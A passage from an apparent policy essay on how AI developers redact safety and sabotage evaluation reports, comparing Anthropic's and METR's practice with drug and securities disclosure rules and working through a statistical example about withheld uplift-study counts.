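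Most drug redactions are easier to trust because a regulator has already examined the complete evidence. In the United States, no regulator routinely does this for AI, and developers are using independent evaluators to fill the gap. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The company said it couldn't publish everything because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive.

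Reviewers with wider access can give readers a better-informed opinion but less of the evidence behind it. Jurkovic and colleagues saw only the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic redacted nothing from their review, although it could have vetoed the whole review. The METR team that produced the November assessment had far more access, but Anthropic cut most of the best evidence from the assessment. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers could at least tell how much they were taking on trust.

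### Commercial secrets and the fear of helping rivals

Many AI redactions have nothing to do with weapons. Anthropic labelled four of the five redactions in its Opus 4.6 sabotage report as intellectual property. The precedents from medicines and securities apply almost directly to such redactions, so the company should explain how publishing the particular words would harm it, and it shouldn't hide facts that its main conclusion depends on.

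EU law limits how rivals can use published trial data, so a drug company that discloses its data keeps much of the benefit. An AI developer that publishes a training method gets no comparable protection, and a rival might use the method within weeks. This is a good reason to let AI companies keep their training methods secret, but a weaker reason to let them withhold how a model performed on a safety test, which rivals usually can't copy.

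In the November assessment, unlike the older cases, commercial and safety motives for redaction can be hard to tell apart. According to METR, Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The aim could be to protect a commercial lead. It could also be to protect the public, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, and someone who believes that AI is advancing dangerously fast could sincerely regard any help to rivals as a public threat.

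If developers could classify all commercially sensitive information as hazardous, they would never have to meet the stricter standards for commercial secrets. A developer that claims a hazard should therefore have to explain how disclosing the particular text would endanger people. Until it does, an objection that disclosure would help competitors should be treated as a commercial reason.

### A doubling without the counts

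To compare the tests on a single redaction, suppose an AI developer reports that novices succeeded twice as often at a laboratory task relevant to biological weapons when its model helped them. The developer withholds how many people took part and how many succeeded, citing public safety.

Here are two studies that would both justify the word "doubled":

| | Successes with AI | Successes without AI | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
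|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small study | 8 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 2.0 | 0.65 to 6.1 |
| Large study | 80 of 400 | 40 of 400 | 2.0 | 1.4 to 2.8 |

The interval is usually calculated from the logarithm of the ratio. The standard error of that logarithm is √(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/m), where a of n people succeeded with AI and b of m succeeded without it. For the small study this is √(1/8 − 1/40 + 1/4 − 1/40), or about 0.57. Multiplying by 1.96 and converting back from logarithms gives a factor of about 3.06. Dividing and multiplying the ratio of 2 by that factor gives the ends of the interval. The large study has ten times as many people, so its standard error is smaller by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

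Both studies found that success doubled with the model, but only the large one is good evidence that the model helps. The small study's results are also compatible with the model reducing success by a third, having no effect, or making success six times as likely. A reader who sees only "doubled" can't tell which kind of study it came from, or whether success rose from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%.

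The counts don't describe any ingredient, technique or way around a safeguard, so the hazard ground doesn't cover them. The developer has already announced that its model doubles success, so publishing the counts would probably do little more to encourage attackers, even if the success rate is high. If the developer still has a serious concern, it could publish the numbers without revealing the nature of the task.

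The EMA would almost certainly reject the redaction, because readers need the counts to judge the result and the agency protects that kind of information from redaction. If the developer claimed commercial harm instead, it would have to explain how a rival could exploit these particular numbers, and the official deciding the claim would have the numbers.

The redaction might survive under the FDA's rules. Exemption 4 protects commercial information, so the developer would have to drop public safety as its reason and show that it customarily keeps such counts private. It would also have to describe a foreseeable commercial harm in reasonable detail, perhaps that rivals could use the results to plan their own tests. Sarepta used similar arguments to keep tables of trial results secret. A judge might never look at the counts and wouldn't weigh the public's need for them.

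The result of the SEC's test for contracts depends on the hidden numbers. In the large study, the counts support the claim and might add little to what investors already know. In the small study, they show that the doubling could easily be due to chance, which would matter to any investor who cared about the claim. A company that had run the small study and told investors without qualification that its model "doubled" success might also be telling a half-truth. SEC staff could settle whether the counts are material by asking for the full text.

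Under Anthropic's policy, the counts would probably stay hidden. They don't fit the public safety ground, which covers information that someone could exploit to cause harm, but "other confidential business information" is broad enough to include them. Anthropic would have to disclose the redaction and try to give a brief reason. If the conclusion about biological weapons depended on the study, the report should count as significantly redacted, because a safety researcher couldn't assess the conclusion without the numbers. Even then, the policy would require an outside review only if the models had also crossed the threshold for automating AI research or the Trust asked for one.

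IQWiG gave reboxetine no credit because Pfizer claimed a benefit it wouldn't let anyone check. The developer in this example is reporting a danger, so a reader who ignored the claim for lack of evidence would treat the model as safer than the developer does. IQWiG's rule should instead apply to any reassurance the developer draws from the study, such as a statement that the effect is too small to matter. Without the counts, a cautious reader can't rule out that the model makes novices six times as likely to succeed. A developer that had run the large study could rule that out by publishing four numbers.
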